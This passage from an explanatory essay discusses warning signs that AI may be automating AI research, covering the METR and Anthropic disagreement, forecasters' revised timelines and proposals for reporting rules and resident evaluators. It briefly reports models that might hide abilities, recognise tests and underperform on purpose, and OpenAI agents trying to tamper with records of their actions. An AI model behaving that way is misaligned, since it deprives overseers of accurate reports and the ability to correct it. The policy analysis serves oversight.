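The disagreement also fits Yudkowsky's prediction that the warning signs would always be open to argument. Anthropic had chosen a number in advance so that everyone would know when to act. When the estimated acceleration of its research came close to that number, it was unclear whether an estimate just below two counted as two, and how much of the acceleration was due to AI. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists a change to this threshold among its policy updates since the previous report, which makes the two reports' conclusions harder to compare.

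When METR and Anthropic disagree, outsiders can't settle the matter themselves because of Anthropic's redactions. Governments can either trust one of them without seeing the data or wait for more evidence and lose some of the warning time.

The companies' own staff may also miss warning signs. Anthropic's report lists among its limitations that models might be better at concealing abilities, and might recognise tests more often, than the company believes. A model that knows it is being tested could deliberately do badly. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Chan and colleagues add that as people do less of the research, they could lose the opportunity and the expertise to notice problems.

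### How far forecasters were surprised

The reaction to METR's assessment shows how well people were reading the signs. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. Its members follow AI progress full-time and have no obvious reason to play down the danger, so they were as likely as anyone outside the companies to recognise the signs early.

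In November, Eli Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo revised their forecasts, according to Mowshowitz's review. Lifland had thought there was an even chance of an AI that could take over AI research by about 2030, and he moved that date to 2027. Kokotajlo had given about a 4% chance to an acceleration like the one METR reported. They calculated that, if METR is right, the speed-up due to AI is five months ahead of their 2027 scenario. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all office work would arrive before 2028.

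Others were surprised too. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's central estimates imply a factor of about 1.8.

Lifland also said he was very worried that humanity might lose control of its future within three to 12 months. If he is right, and METR's report was the first sign that persuaded people like him, many governments would not have enough time left to pass a law.

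Mowshowitz thinks the forecasters should have changed their minds months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been saying much the same about their own progress. He thinks people discounted these public signs because they came from companies with something to sell. Discounting corporate announcements is usually sensible, but here it delayed the forecasters' response to what may have been a real warning.

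The size of the revision is not itself evidence that AI is about to take over AI research. The forecasters changed their minds largely because of one report, so their agreement doesn't amount to several independent warnings. If METR overestimated the acceleration, the forecasters probably did too.

Naam thinks the standard tests are misleading them. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* extends his comparison of those tests with OpenAI's own records to October. From June, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or the trend in METR's tests would predict, and the gap has been widening. He attributes the gap to the tests, which need tasks with clear answers, while real work is messier.

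This is compatible with OpenAI's report that its agents' success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October, from 23% to 46%, because 46% is still far short of 80%. Lower success rates may be more useful to watch for early warning. An AI that succeeds half the time is unreliable on its own, but it can speed up research if people can check its work easily, and its progress is an earlier sign of what it may soon do reliably.

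If Naam is right, the danger for now is a false alarm. Companies and governments might pay for urgent measures that turn out to be unnecessary, and people might take the next warning less seriously. How much harm a false alarm does depends on the response. Asking companies to publish more data does little harm, while halting their research for a year could delay useful medicines and much else.

### Proposals for earlier warning

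In a September 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues also propose ways to make the signs visible sooner. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They point out that companies use the most important systems internally first, so they could automate much of their research before anyone outside knew. They find that existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover this internal use or don't specify which figures companies have to report.

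Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to send standard reports to officials and independent auditors. The figures in these reports would help officials judge how likely an intelligence explosion is and whether one has begun, and Cunningham and colleagues want many of them published. To show whether people are still in control, companies would also explain who decides to use AI more widely in research, how they supervise it, and what has gone wrong.

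The paper also suggests that independent experts could test a model before a company uses it internally, or work inside the company permanently. American nuclear power stations already have resident government inspectors. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting such evaluators, and Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI was allowing them in at least some form by early December. By then, Amodei had published a second essay listing five things he thought AI legislation should include.

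Resident evaluators could shorten the delay before outsiders learn of a change. METR needed 11 weeks to examine one company, partly because it had to learn how the company measured its own progress. An evaluator already working there might notice a change within days. But evaluators whose access depends on the company's goodwill may hesitate to criticise it. A legal right of access would address this problem better than a voluntary promise. A company that can remove the evaluators' evidence from public reports can still keep the public from learning of a change.

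Almost all of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed favoured more transparency of some kind. They were divided on red lines, which are limits that should trigger a strong response from companies or governments if an AI crosses them. Knowing about a danger sooner helps only if someone is ready to act. Chan and colleagues argue that normal policymaking would be too slow once an intelligence explosion began, so governments need to prepare their responses in advance.

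The paper suggests emergency plans, war games and ways to pause particular AI research projects in data centres. It also suggests that governments consider limiting how much a company's AI can improve within a given period. Like the automatic safeguard that stopped the flash crash, such a limit could slow a sudden rise before anyone understood its cause. But the exchange's computers could read prices directly, whereas a regulator would need a measure of AI capability that the company could not easily dispute or manipulate. The paper also warns that a government could abuse these powers, for example by slowing down every company except one it favours.
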